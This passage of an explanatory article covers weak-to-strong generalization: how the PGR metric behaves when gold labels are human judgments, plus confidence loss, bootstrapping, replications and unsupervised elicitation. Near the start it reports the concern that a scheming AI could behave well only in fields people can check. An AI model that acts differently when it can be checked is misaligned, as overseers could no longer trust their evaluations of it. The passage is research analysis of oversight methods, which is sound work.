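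Lessons from tasks with gold labels can therefore carry over to similar tasks, which supports Ansh's advice to test on fields that resemble the ones that matter. But it is hard to know which fields are similar enough. Researchers had the right chess moves, so they could find out that filters don't carry over to chess. They couldn't run the same check on a task that nobody can score. Methods can also fail to carry over from experiments to ordinary use, as Anthropic found when it tried a method with a high PGR in production training.

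A model might also behave differently on purpose. Ansh points out that an AI could probably tell which fields people can check, and a scheming AI could behave well only in those. Jan Leike, one of Burns's co-authors, has the same worry. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, he calls using the method without gold labels a "leap of faith on generalization" and says he is not a fan of taking it. Results from other settings and a few very expensive checks could reduce how much has to be taken on faith.

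Leike also suggests a use that avoids the leap. People could train their main model in some other way and use weak-to-strong training on human labels to build a separate reward model that evaluates it. If the two disagreed, people would know to investigate, even if they didn't know which was right.

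## What does the score mean when the right answers are human judgments?

The best move in a chess puzzle doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and an expert can usually look up or test the answer to a science question. But a label in a dataset of moral judgments records what some people thought, and other people might have chosen a different "right" answer. The PGR formula is the same for all three, because it only compares how often each model's answers match the gold labels.

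Burns and colleagues used both factual labels and human judgments. Their 22 language datasets include science questions, reading comprehension, and four datasets of moral judgments. The labels in their reward modeling task are all human preferences. Some datasets fall in between, such as one of tweets labeled positive or negative. For confidentiality, the plots show numbers instead of dataset names, so readers can't tell whether students did better on the moral tasks or the factual ones.

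### Four datasets of moral judgments

The moral tasks come from ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, created to test whether language models can predict widely shared moral judgments. Collin Burns worked on it three years before the weak-to-strong experiments. English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote short scenarios on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Other workers then labeled the scenarios again, and the researchers threw out those with too little agreement:

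| Dataset | What the model has to judge | Rule for keeping an example |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | At least 4 of 5 labelers agree |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a supposed duty of a job or role, is reasonable | At least 4 of 5 labelers agree |
| Virtue | Whether a character trait fits a person's behavior | All 3 labelers agree |
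| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant | A majority of 7 labelers agrees |

In one deontology example, a high school teacher's reasonable duties include giving students feedback but not cooking them dinner. The researchers meant the examples to be this clear and deliberately avoided moral dilemmas.

The utilitarianism labels depend least on fact. Workers ranked situations from the viewpoint of a typical American, so each label is a guess about other people's tastes, and up to three of the seven labelers may have disagreed with it.

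Hendrycks and colleagues report their agreement rate for a fifth dataset, on everyday morality, which the weak-to-strong experiments didn't use. Ten workers in India labeled each short test example, and their majority matched the original labels 93.9% of the time. The researchers suspect that many mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings rather than different values.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a useful test, though. When EleutherAI repeated the experiments with open models, its supervisor, student and ceiling all had a ROC AUC above 0.999 on three ETHICS datasets. That left no gap to recover, so EleutherAI excluded those datasets. Such a high score is surprising for a supervisor with only half a billion parameters, and EleutherAI doesn't explain it. The models may have predicted the answers from something in the examples other than their moral content.

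### Preferences between chatbot responses

The reward modeling data came from OpenAI's proprietary datasets for training ChatGPT's reward models. A labeler saw a conversation and two possible responses, and the gold label is the one the labeler preferred. Burns and colleagues don't describe a vote or any other way of settling disagreements.

The closest published agreement rate is for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI says it trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that the labelers who produced the model's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A separate group, who hadn't taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

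Researchers who know the task well may agree with each other no more often than labelers do. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers comparing two summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Using the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

Wen and colleagues used newer, public data from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 for their chat preference task. For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 labelers in the United States rated responses on a five-point scale (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three disagreed strongly. The team kept the three ratings closest to each other, removed labelers who often disagreed with the rest, and dropped about 10% of the examples, whose remaining ratings were still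 too far apart. In total, the team left out about half of all annotations.

The team measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For helpfulness, it was 0.465 at first, 0.706 after the team clarified the instructions and improved quality control, and 0.791 after the final filtering.

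Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected direct comparisons from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. For each pair, they kept the three verdicts closest to one another, and they excluded the pair if even those were far apart, partly because such tasks might be "overly subjective". Agreement between annotators in the finished dataset, measured by kappa, is 0.890.

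These high figures partly reflect the filtering, since keeping the closest three of five ratings would raise agreement even if people rated at random. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) put the discarded HelpSteer2 ratings back and calculated each person's preference from the difference between their two ratings. Kappa was only 0.389, and people's preferences diverged on 24% of the pairs. A difference between two ratings is noisier than a single rating, which explains some of the drop but probably not all.

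Zhang and colleagues then examined why people disagreed on 50 HelpSteer2 pairs. The amount of detail contributed to the disagreement in 44% of pairs, formatting in 32%, and factual or other errors in the responses in 24%. A pair could have more than one cause. Much of the disagreement was therefore about taste, and it is unclear what the correct label would be when one person wants a short answer and another wants a long one.

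A reward model trained on people's combined verdicts still tends to favor one response when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2, and it predicted an average difference of 1.57 rating points between the two responses when people agreed and 1.22 when they didn't. PGR also counts the model's answer on a contested pair as either right or wrong, if the test includes that pair.

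Some preference judgments, however, are about correctness rather than taste. In the finished HelpSteer2 dataset, helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.94 with correctness ratings and only 0.06 with verbosity ratings, so a "helpful" response there is mostly one the labelers judged correct. HelpSteer3 leaves out potentially unsafe requests and responses, so a high PGR on it would be little evidence of how a student handles them.

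### Agreeing with the labelers can beat being right

Weak-to-strong experiments are meant to model situations where human judgment fails. But when the gold labels are human judgments, those judgments also define a perfect score. A PGR of 1 then means that the student matches the labelers' judgments as often as a model trained directly on them does.

Human judgments can reasonably serve as the right answers if the labelers are much better judges than the models. In the analogy, the small model represents fallible people, and the labelers represent someone who can judge the work properly. The analogy works less well when the strong model can detect the labelers' mistakes.

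Suppose the task is to choose between two responses. People's considered judgment here means the choice they would make with enough time and information. The gold labels match that judgment on 85% of the test. The ceiling model matches the gold labels on 92% and the weak supervisor matches them on 70%, so the gap is 22 points.

| Model | Matches considered judgment | Matches the labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
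| Student A | 100% | 85% | 0.68 |
| Student B | 90% | 95% | 1.14 |
| Strong ceiling | 77% to 93% | 92% | 1 |

Student A always gives the considered judgment. It loses points wherever the labelers were wrong, and its PGR is 15/22, or 0.68. Student B does the same except that it copies two thirds of the labelers' mistakes. B is a worse judge than A, but it matches the labels on 95% of the test, so it gets a higher PGR of 25/22, or 1.14.

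The ceiling model must also have learned some of the labelers' mistakes. Since 15% of the test labels are wrong, a model that matches 92% of the labels must match wrong ones on at least 7% of the test. The ceiling could agree with considered judgment on anywhere from 77% to 93% of the test, and so could any student with a PGR of 1.

A student model that always gives the considered judgment reaches a PGR of 1 only if the labels match considered judgment at least as often as the ceiling model matches the labels. Researchers can measure how often the ceiling model matches the labels, but they usually have no measurement of how often the labels match considered judgment.

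The 85% figure is realistic. If one response in each pair is truly better, and each labeler independently picks it with probability p, two labelers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives a p of about 0.84. If labelers tend to make the same mistakes, p is lower, because some of their agreement is on wrong answers.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an OpenAI paper that predates PGR, warns that using the same labelers to train and test a model can show that the model fits their judgments, but not that those judgments "capture what we really care about".

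The formula is also the same regardless of whose judgments they are. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that alignment techniques are "value-agnostic" and could also align a model with harmful values. If a group of bigots had labeled the data, a high PGR would mean the student had learned to agree with them.

### Random mistakes do less harm than shared ones

Student B gains its advantage from mistakes that a model can predict. If labelers usually prefer confident answers, for example, a student can learn to prefer them too. It might learn this from its weak supervisor, which learned from the same labelers, or from human writing in its pretraining data.

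Mistakes that follow no pattern have a different effect. Suppose someone takes perfect test labels for a two-way task and flips a random fraction f of them. A model's measured accuracy becomes:

measured accuracy = f + (1 − 2f) × true accuracy

This shrinks every difference between models by the same factor, so the factor cancels out of PGR. Take the supervisor, student and ceiling from the first example, with true accuracies of 60%, 72% and 84%. Flipping 15% of the labels changes their scores to 57%, 65.4% and 73.8%, but PGR is still 0.5. The gap between supervisor and ceiling shrinks from 24 points to 16.8, which makes PGR less precise, but a larger test can make up for that.

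To judge how far to trust PGR on a set of judgments, researchers therefore need to know both how often the labelers agree and whether their mistakes follow a pattern. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement between labelers, similarly distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn.

Some evidence suggests that careful instructions reduce shared biases. Earlier research found that style and sycophancy substantially influence people's preferences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), labelers explained their choices in writing, and only 5.9% of the explanations mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned sycophantic factors. But people don't always know why they prefer something, and someone persuaded by a confident tone will probably say the answer was correct.

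A more direct remedy is to have better judges provide the gold labels. Burns and colleagues suggest testing whether third graders supervising the strongest models would give similar results, and having people label examples outside their expertise. Experts could then provide the gold labels. They would still make mistakes, but they could catch many of the supervisors' errors.

### Safety, toxicity and legal reasoning

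Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, tried the method on tasks closer to the ones people want aligned models to do. They used GPT-1 and two sizes of GPT-2, all old and very small by 2024.

In the safety task, the models had to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. The data contained 6,421 unsafe requests and 5,047 safe ones, and the researchers had ChatGPT write safe requests because the existing datasets had too few. GPT-2 small supervised GPT-2 medium. The supervisor scored 72.5% and the student 75.0%, and the ceiling was 86.3%, so PGR was 0.18. Having several supervisors vote on the labels raised the student's score to 75.4%, but PGR fell to 0.17 because the supervisors' score rose more.

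A model could match some of these labels by recognizing ChatGPT's style, without considering whether a request is dangerous. Some labels are also debatable. For example, a request for help building a website that automatically plays adult videos is labeled unsafe, though many people would consider it distasteful but not dangerous.

In the toxicity task, the models had to continue a piece of text without becoming offensive. The final scores came from another model, Perspective API, which rates how toxic a comment is. Average toxicity was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. Ye and colleagues report a PGR of 0.373, which is the share of the gap that the student did not recover. Their own formula gives 0.037/0.059, or 0.627.

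A lower toxicity score doesn't mean the text is good. The student continued one sentence about virtual reality sickness with "i am a black knight in the face of the world", which was less toxic than the supervisor's continuation but was nonsense.

In the legal reasoning task, the models had to decide whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question. The student did better than its supervisor and worse than the ceiling. This task is closer to a factual one, since lawyers can often settle the answer by reading the policy.

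The study shows that a student can outperform its supervisor on tasks with names like "safety" and "toxicity". This result is weak evidence about values, because the safety gain was only 2.5 points and the labels partly measure other things.

The labels in later work can also be questionable. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) includes a task in which models learn to give harmless answers. On a question about a lethal poison, ChatGPT-4o judged one weakly supervised student's answer to be safer than the dataset's preferred answer. If ChatGPT-4o was right, a score based on matching the dataset's choices could have penalized the student for giving a better answer. But ChatGPT-4o has its own biases, so its judgments are also a fallible standard.

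In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei tested moral judgments without any supervisor. Their method searches for a set of labels that are consistent according to a pretrained model. On most of the ETHICS tasks they tried, training a model on these labels worked about as well as training it on human ones. Utilitarianism was the hardest task for every model. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences, but the dataset's labels may also contribute, since its rule for agreement was the loosest.

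### Are uncontested norms enough?

One reply is that a safe model doesn't need to settle moral controversies. A company can trust an AI with its servers without knowing what it thinks about capital punishment, as long as the AI doesn't lie to the staff or steal customer data. Nearly everyone agrees on norms like these, so labels for clear cases should be very good.

If labels match considered judgment on 99% of a test, the ceiling matches the labels on 97%, and the supervisor matches them on 70%, then a student that always gives the considered judgment gets a PGR of 29/27, or 1.07. The student is no longer at a disadvantage for being right. The 93.9% match between Indian and Western labelers suggests that agreement on simple cases extends across at least some cultures.

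Shared norms can come from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as well as from paid labelers. Alizadeh and colleagues also tested models on 8,094 statements from a benchmark that researchers on an earlier project, Delphi, had based on the declaration. Each statement applies a right to people of a particular nationality, religion or other group. Pretrained models got about 12% of the statements wrong and chatbots about 10%, so models clearly have room to improve even on norms with wide formal support.

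The reply works best when people agree on the norm but the facts are hard to establish. Nearly everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't hide a security hole in its code, but it is hard to tell whether a million lines of code contain one. In an experiment, researchers can plant a security hole and record where it is. The gold label is then a fact, so PGR doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code.

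It works less well when a model has to weigh one norm against another. Most people want an assistant to be helpful and to avoid causing harm, but they disagree about which requests it should refuse. Zhang and colleagues studied 50 disagreements from MultiPref, another set of preferences between chatbot responses. Refusals on safety grounds played a part in 16% of them. In another 20%, both responses were refusals and people disagreed about which was better. In one contested request, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet.

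A model that acts only on uncontested norms also has to recognize which norms are contested. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this in 2020 with scenarios that had split the users of an online forum. Three language models distinguished these scenarios from clear-cut ones with a ROC AUC of 0.56 to 0.69, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Those models are long out of date. More recently, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of opinions instead of a single score, which raised ROC AUC for spotting contested pairs by 0.16 over standard reward models.

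Unanimous labels can still be wrong. If five reviewers all miss the same security hole, they will agree that the code is safe, and their label would pass the consensus rules of both ETHICS and HelpSteer. Weak-to-strong experiments are supposed to model this kind of failure, and filtering for agreement can't remove it.

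## Why is the score high on some tasks and near zero on others?

The best-known result from the original experiments is that GPT-4 recovered about half of the performance gap on language tasks. On chess puzzles, PGR ranged from near zero to above 40%, and on reward modeling it was usually about 10%. Burns and colleagues listed the difference between language tasks and reward modeling as an open question. Later experiments suggest some explanations, but they have also produced very different scores on the same kinds of task.

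### The original results

These results date from 2023 and 2024 and describe OpenAI's models of that time. The settings differed in more than their subject matter:

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Judges whether an answer is right | Writes the best next move | Scores two responses separately |
| Weak label | A probability | A single move | A probability |
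| Largest student | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | About GPT-3.5 level |
| PGR with basic training | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, up to more than 40% when the models were close in size | About 10%, almost never above 20% |
| Effect of a larger student | PGR rises | PGR falls | PGR stays low |

For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues turned 22 datasets into yes-or-no questions. If a multiple-choice question had one right option and three wrong ones, they kept the right option and one wrong option, and the model judged each separately. If one answer still made up more than 55% of a dataset, they dropped examples at random until the two answers were equally common.

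The chess experiment used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisor, another 50,000 for it to label, and 5,000 to test the models. The model reads the moves that led to a position and writes the next one. The pretraining data included games between fairly strong players, but the moves they played were often not the best ones.

The format may explain part of the difference between chess and the language tasks. On a yes-or-no question, a student that rejects a wrong label is automatically right. Most chess positions allow dozens of moves, so a student that rejects its supervisor's bad move still has to find the best one. The language labels are also probabilities, which show the supervisor's confidence, while a chess label gives only a move. But neither difference explains the low scores on reward modeling, which also has two possible answers and uses probabilities as labels.

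### When half the answers are correct

Balanced questions make results easier to interpret, because guessing gets 50%. They also stop a model from scoring well by always giving the more common answer. Wen and colleagues still used yes-or-no tasks in 2026. In their coding task, they balanced the labels at every level of difficulty so that a model couldn't infer the answer from how hard the problem was.

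In real use, however, the answers are rarely balanced, and this can change PGR a lot. Suppose three models check code for security holes:

| | Holes it catches | Safe code it clears | Accuracy if half the code has holes | Accuracy if 5% has holes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 60% | 80% | 70% | 79% |
| Strong student | 90% | 75% | 82.5% | 75.8% |
| Strong ceiling | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
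| PGR | | | 0.63 | −0.30 |

The student catches many more holes than its supervisor but raises slightly more false alarms. The same behavior is a clear improvement on a balanced test, but when holes are rare, the extra false alarms outweigh the extra catches and the student scores below its supervisor. Someone who cares mainly about catching holes would still prefer the student, so the lower score isn't necessarily the fairer one.

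Strong models can also outperform the weaker models that supervise them on tasks other than classification, although most of the evidence still comes from classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) describes training strong models on a weaker model's attempts at interactive tasks, which require a series of actions. The strong models consistently did better than the weak one, and the paper reports recovering up to 39.4% of the ceiling model's performance.

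### The confidence loss

The largest improvement in the original experiments came from the confidence loss, which rewards the student for standing by its own confident predictions. For one training example, it is:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student's prediction, weak label) + α × CE(student's prediction, student's hardened prediction)

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The hardened prediction is 1 if the student's own probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weight α rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

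The two terms are equivalent to training on one blended target:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × hardened prediction

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the student gives it 80%. Basic training would pull the student toward 30%. With α at 0.75 and a threshold below 80%, the target is instead 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%. The student therefore becomes slightly more confident that its supervisor is wrong.

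Once α reaches 0.5, a weak label can no longer move the target across 50%, away from the student's hardened answer. For the largest students, this happens about 13% of the way through training. After that, the weak labels can still change the student's answers, but only indirectly, by making the student more confident about some examples than others. Most of the supervisor's direct influence therefore comes early, when the student is learning which task to do. This fits the idea that weak labels draw out knowledge the student already has, and it also means that later training relies heavily on the student's own answers.

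With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than basic training. It also helped little or did harm on some datasets, such as those where larger models eventually did worse even with gold labels.

### What the threshold assumes

Burns and colleagues didn't fix the threshold at 50% but set it separately for each batch, the group of examples that the model processes before each update, so that exactly half of the student's predictions fell above it. In a batch of 32, the 16 answers to which the student gave the highest probability of being correct became 1 and the other 16 became 0. Without a rule like this, a student that started labeling nearly every answer correct could keep reinforcing that tendency.

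Like EleutherAI's cutoff, the rule relies on knowing that half of the answers are correct. If only 6 of the 32 answers in the batch were correct, the rule would still mark 16 as correct, and at least 10 of those marks would be wrong even if the student had ranked the answers perfectly. When the data is unbalanced, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the share of correct answers from the supervisor's predictions. This works only if those predictions give roughly the right share.

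This information probably doesn't explain most of the rise to 80%. Burns and colleagues found that the balancing rule made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models, though it helped significantly in a few cases. They also say the rule is practical only when there are few possible answers, which makes the method hard to use for chess or written responses.

Batch size also matters, because forcing an even split causes proportionally more errors in small batches. In balanced data, a random batch of 32 contains 16 correct answers, give or take about 3, while a batch of 4 contains 2, give or take 1. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports only a slight improvement from the confidence loss. Its experiments used small batches, and kept α at 0.2 to limit the resulting instability, so they tested a much weaker version of the method.

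### Training through intermediate models

Bootstrapping, which worked best in chess, uses a chain of increasingly large models to replace one large step between supervisor and student with several smaller ones. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models before the final student, with 50,000 new puzzles at each step. Accuracy kept rising as the students got larger, whereas it had leveled off with direct training.

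"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" suggests that bootstrapping helps when PGR falls as the gap between the models grows. This happened only in chess, which would explain why bootstrapping did little in the other two settings.

That is probably not the whole explanation, because a chain should help somewhat even if PGR is the same at every step. Suppose the supervisor gets 60%, the ceilings for three increasingly large students are 64%, 68% and 72%, and each student recovers a tenth of its gap. Training the largest student directly gives 61.2%. Training the three in sequence gives 60.4%, then 61.2%, then 62.2%, because each supervisor is slightly better than the one before. If reward models don't gain even this much, the errors that remain after one step may be errors that the next model also learns easily. But the chain would add only one point over direct training, so a preliminary experiment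 could also have missed it.

In 2026, Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried a similar chain on chess puzzles, using Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. With unfiltered weak labels, the largest student reached 38.1% accuracy through direct training and 39.1% through the chain. Its ceiling was 40.0%, so direct training had left little to recover. When they filtered out labels that were probably wrong, direct training gave 44.1% and the chain 48.2%, both above the ceiling. The ceiling model had trained on the same number of puzzles with gold labels, but those puzzles were not selected by the filter.

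### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI tested whether the language results held for open models, with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B. It used the original 22 datasets, a second version of one of them and two new ones. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that remained after excluding the four on which all the models were nearly perfect.

This is good evidence that the basic effect is common on language tasks. It doesn't show that the effect is the same size as in the original experiments, because EleutherAI measured ROC AUC instead of accuracy and included the confidence loss in its standard training.

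The evidence for the confidence loss itself is weaker. It won on 16 of 21 datasets, but its average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on a t-test and p = 0.079 on a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences). If the method made no difference, it would win on 16 or more datasets only about 1.3% of the time. The two tests give higher p-values because they also consider the size of the differences, which suggests that the method usually helped a little and occasionally hurt more.

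The result doesn't contradict the rise to nearly 80%. EleutherAI estimates that its models correspond to a part of the original size range where the confidence loss had little effect. The team also tried other loss functions, retraining the student on its own labels, and several ways of correcting the weak labels using the strong model's activations, but none helped consistently. The team concluded that basic training may already bring out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge about these tasks.

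### Newer chess results

Low scores are not a fixed feature of chess. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a different recovery score, which starts from the untrained student instead of the weak supervisor, but their accuracies can be used to calculate PGR. Here are the results for their largest student in each of two model families, both trained on unfiltered weak labels:

| | OLMo2, 1B supervising 13B | Qwen3, 0.6B supervising 14B |
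|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 28.5% | 6.9% |
| Strong student | 38.3% | 38.1% |
| Strong ceiling | 54.5% | 39.9% |
| PGR | 0.38 | 0.95 |

The students are almost equally good at the puzzles. The Qwen student has a much higher PGR because its supervisor was far worse and its ceiling far lower. PGR also didn't fall steadily as the Qwen students got larger. It was 0.94 at 1.7 billion parameters, 0.68 at 4 billion, 0.89 at 8 billion and 0.95 at 14 billion.

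Scores vary by task even when the method and the models stay the same. According to Anthropic, a method that AI agents developed on chat preferences recovered 0.94 of the performance gap on math and 0.47 on coding. Wen and colleagues found that another of the agents' methods worked on math but failed on coding. It relied on answers the strong model gave before any training, and those answers were much worse for code.

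### What a headline figure means

A single PGR figure for many tasks mostly reflects which tasks the researchers chose. Suppose PGR is 0.5 on each of 22 language tasks, 0.1 on chess and 0.1 on reward modeling. The same results give a median of 0.5 across all 24 tasks, but an average of 0.23 across the three settings, because the 22 language tasks then count as one.

Neither figure predicts what would happen on a new task. That would require a sample of tasks resembling the ones people will need to supervise, but the 22 datasets were just popular benchmarks. A headline figure is more useful for comparing two training methods on the same tasks and models, if the results for individual tasks are also available.

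### Errors the student can learn

Part of the variation between tasks comes from the kinds of mistakes supervisors make. Burns and colleagues tested this by flipping as many gold labels as a real weak supervisor gets wrong. They flipped labels at random in one version, and in others they flipped the labels on the longest questions or on those that were hardest for the ceiling model. PGR varied greatly between these versions, even though the labels were equally accurate. Students quickly learned errors that depended on question length, but random errors had no pattern to learn.

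Li and Cai give a mathematical example with two imaginary worlds. The weak supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors.

Real models show a related pattern. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets and measured how similar each student was to its supervisor. Their measure corrects for chance, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated:

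similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On a yes-or-no task, two such models would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues found that students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. They suggest that less similar models know different things, which the student can combine. The result is a correlation, so some other feature of those tasks could be responsible.

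The data can matter as much as the task. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* includes an image-classification experiment in which the student learned from photos altered in ways its supervisor hadn't trained on. For 11 of 19 kinds of alteration, the student did worse than its supervisor.

### Why did reward modeling do worst?

Of the original settings, reward modeling is the closest to how companies align their models, so its 10% score is the most worrying result. Burns and colleagues took it as a sign that reinforcement learning from human feedback may work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers improve the method.

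Differences in training explain only a small part of the difference in scores. The language students stopped training early, based on the weak labels, and the reward models didn't, but stopping the reward models at the ideal point would have raised their PGR by only about 5 points. The performance gap for reward models was also fairly small, with accuracies between roughly 60% and 72%, but small gaps and random disagreement among labelers make PGR less precise rather than consistently lowering it.

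Burns and colleagues suggest that comparing two chatbot responses may not be a salient task for a pretrained model, meaning that the ability may not be easy to draw out. In support of this, extra training on the conversations without their ratings raised PGR by 10 to 20 points.

Another possible reason is that the ceiling model learns things from gold labels that the student can't know. OpenAI's labelers may have had particular preferences about length, tone or when to refuse. If 6 points of a 10-point gap come from learning these preferences, and the weak labels don't convey them, a student that recovers the other 4 points still gets a PGR of only 0.4. The low score would reflect the student's failure to learn what these labelers wanted, even if training had brought out the model's knowledge of what makes a good response.

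More recent results make it doubtful that reward modeling is always the worst case. On Wen and colleagues' chat preference task, the best of four existing methods reached a PGR of 0.23 after a week of tuning, but most existing methods also got only about 0.2 on their math and coding tasks. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* gives results for six sets of preference data and two pairs of models. With basic training, they were:

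| Preference data | Llama: gain / gap, in points | Llama: PGR | Qwen: gain / gap, in points | Qwen: PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 1.7 / 5.3 | 0.32 | −3.1 / 3.5 | −0.88 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.1 / 3.2 | 0.99 | 0.5 / 0.3 | 1.73 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.7 / 2.4 | 0.73 | −0.4 / 0.5 | −0.89 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 3.1 / 2.5 | 1.23 | 1.5 / 0.9 | 1.61 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.9 / 3.4 | 1.46 | 0.8 / 0.1 | About 10 |
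| RAIL | 1.0 / 1.8 | 0.56 | −0.5 / 2.7 | −0.19 |

The gaps, calculated here from the gains and PGRs, are so small that many individual scores mean little. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 0.84 for Llama and −0.16 for Qwen. The confidence loss did better than basic training in six of the twelve cases and worse in the other six.

The Llama students did far better than OpenAI's reward models had in 2023. This may be partly because Meta had already trained these Llama models as chat assistants, while the 2023 models had only been pretrained. But Qwen's standard models were also trained for chat, and on the same data they did slightly worse than their supervisors overall.

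## How much of the gap would be recovered without the supervisor?

Meta's chat-trained Llama models could probably judge responses fairly well before they were trained on any weak labels, but PGR counts that ability as a result of weak supervision. The formula omits the no-supervisor baseline, which is the accuracy the strong model reaches through prompting or unsupervised training, without weak or gold labels.

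Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of a test right and the ceiling model gets 85%. The strong model gets 78% "zero-shot", meaning from a description of the task, with no examples or extra training. After training on weak labels, it gets 80%, so PGR is 20/25, or 0.80. Using the zero-shot accuracy instead gives 18/25, or 0.72, so only 2 of the 20 points recovered depended on having a supervisor.

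Comparing weak supervision with a bare prompt is the most direct test of whether PGR measures elicitation. If the prompt does as well, the strong model already had the ability and didn't need the weak labels to show it. The labels might still have raised the model to 80% if nobody had found a good prompt.

### Prompting in the original experiments

Burns and colleagues made this comparison on seven of their language tasks, using zero-shot prompts and five-shot prompts, which show the model five labeled examples before the question. Most model sizes did badly with both. For the largest models, five-shot prompts with gold labels were competitive on many tasks with fine-tuning on gold labels, which sets the strong ceiling.

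Five-shot prompting isn't quite a no-supervisor baseline, since the prompt contains five correct answers. But a model can hardly learn science or reading comprehension from five answers. They mostly show it the task and the answer format.

Accuracy was lower when the five labels in the prompt came from the weak supervisor instead. For the largest students, though, these prompts matched or beat basic fine-tuning on all of the supervisor's labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than prompting. The best evidence that training added something beyond a prompt therefore comes from this method, which relies most on the student's own answers.

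One commenter on an AI safety forum inferred from these curves that data leakage accounted for much of the recovery. If five-shot prompting recovers most of the gap, the commenter reasoned, the weak supervisor is just eliciting knowledge that is already there. The claim about elicitation is hard to dispute, and Burns and colleagues say much the same. The claim about leakage is less certain, because a good zero-shot score shows that a model has an ability but not where the ability came from. Burns and colleagues suspect that pretraining leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning. If so, weak labels would matter more on tasks the model has never seen, but the researchers hadn't tested this.

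In chess, the models could find some of the best moves even before fine-tuning, and some students of much weaker supervisors did worse than models of the same size that had not been fine-tuned. PGR can still be positive when this happens. If the supervisor solves 10% of the puzzles, the strong model solves 40% before fine-tuning and 30% after, and the ceiling is 70%, PGR is 0.33 even though fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Some of the supervisors used by Goel and colleagues were also less accurate than the student had been before training, and their labels lowered its accuracy.

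### Training a model on its own labels

A bare prompt may not bring out everything a model can do. Unsupervised elicitation goes further by training the model on labels it generates itself. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns and Leike, 2025) introduced one such method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM).

ICM searches for a set of labels that fit together, using this score:

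score = α × Σ log P(label | its example, all the other labeled examples) − number of contradictions

The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels follow one concept. The second term penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same math problem as correct. Without it, the search could label everything "true", which is easy to predict but useless. α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

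The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and have the model predict its label, with the labeled examples in the prompt.
3. Resolve any contradictions this creates, changing earlier labels if necessary.
4. Keep the changes if the score rises. If it falls, keep them only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

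After many repetitions, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels. They tested ICM with Llama models on four tasks:

| Task | Zero-shot | Trained on own labels | Trained on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution correct? | 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's choices) |
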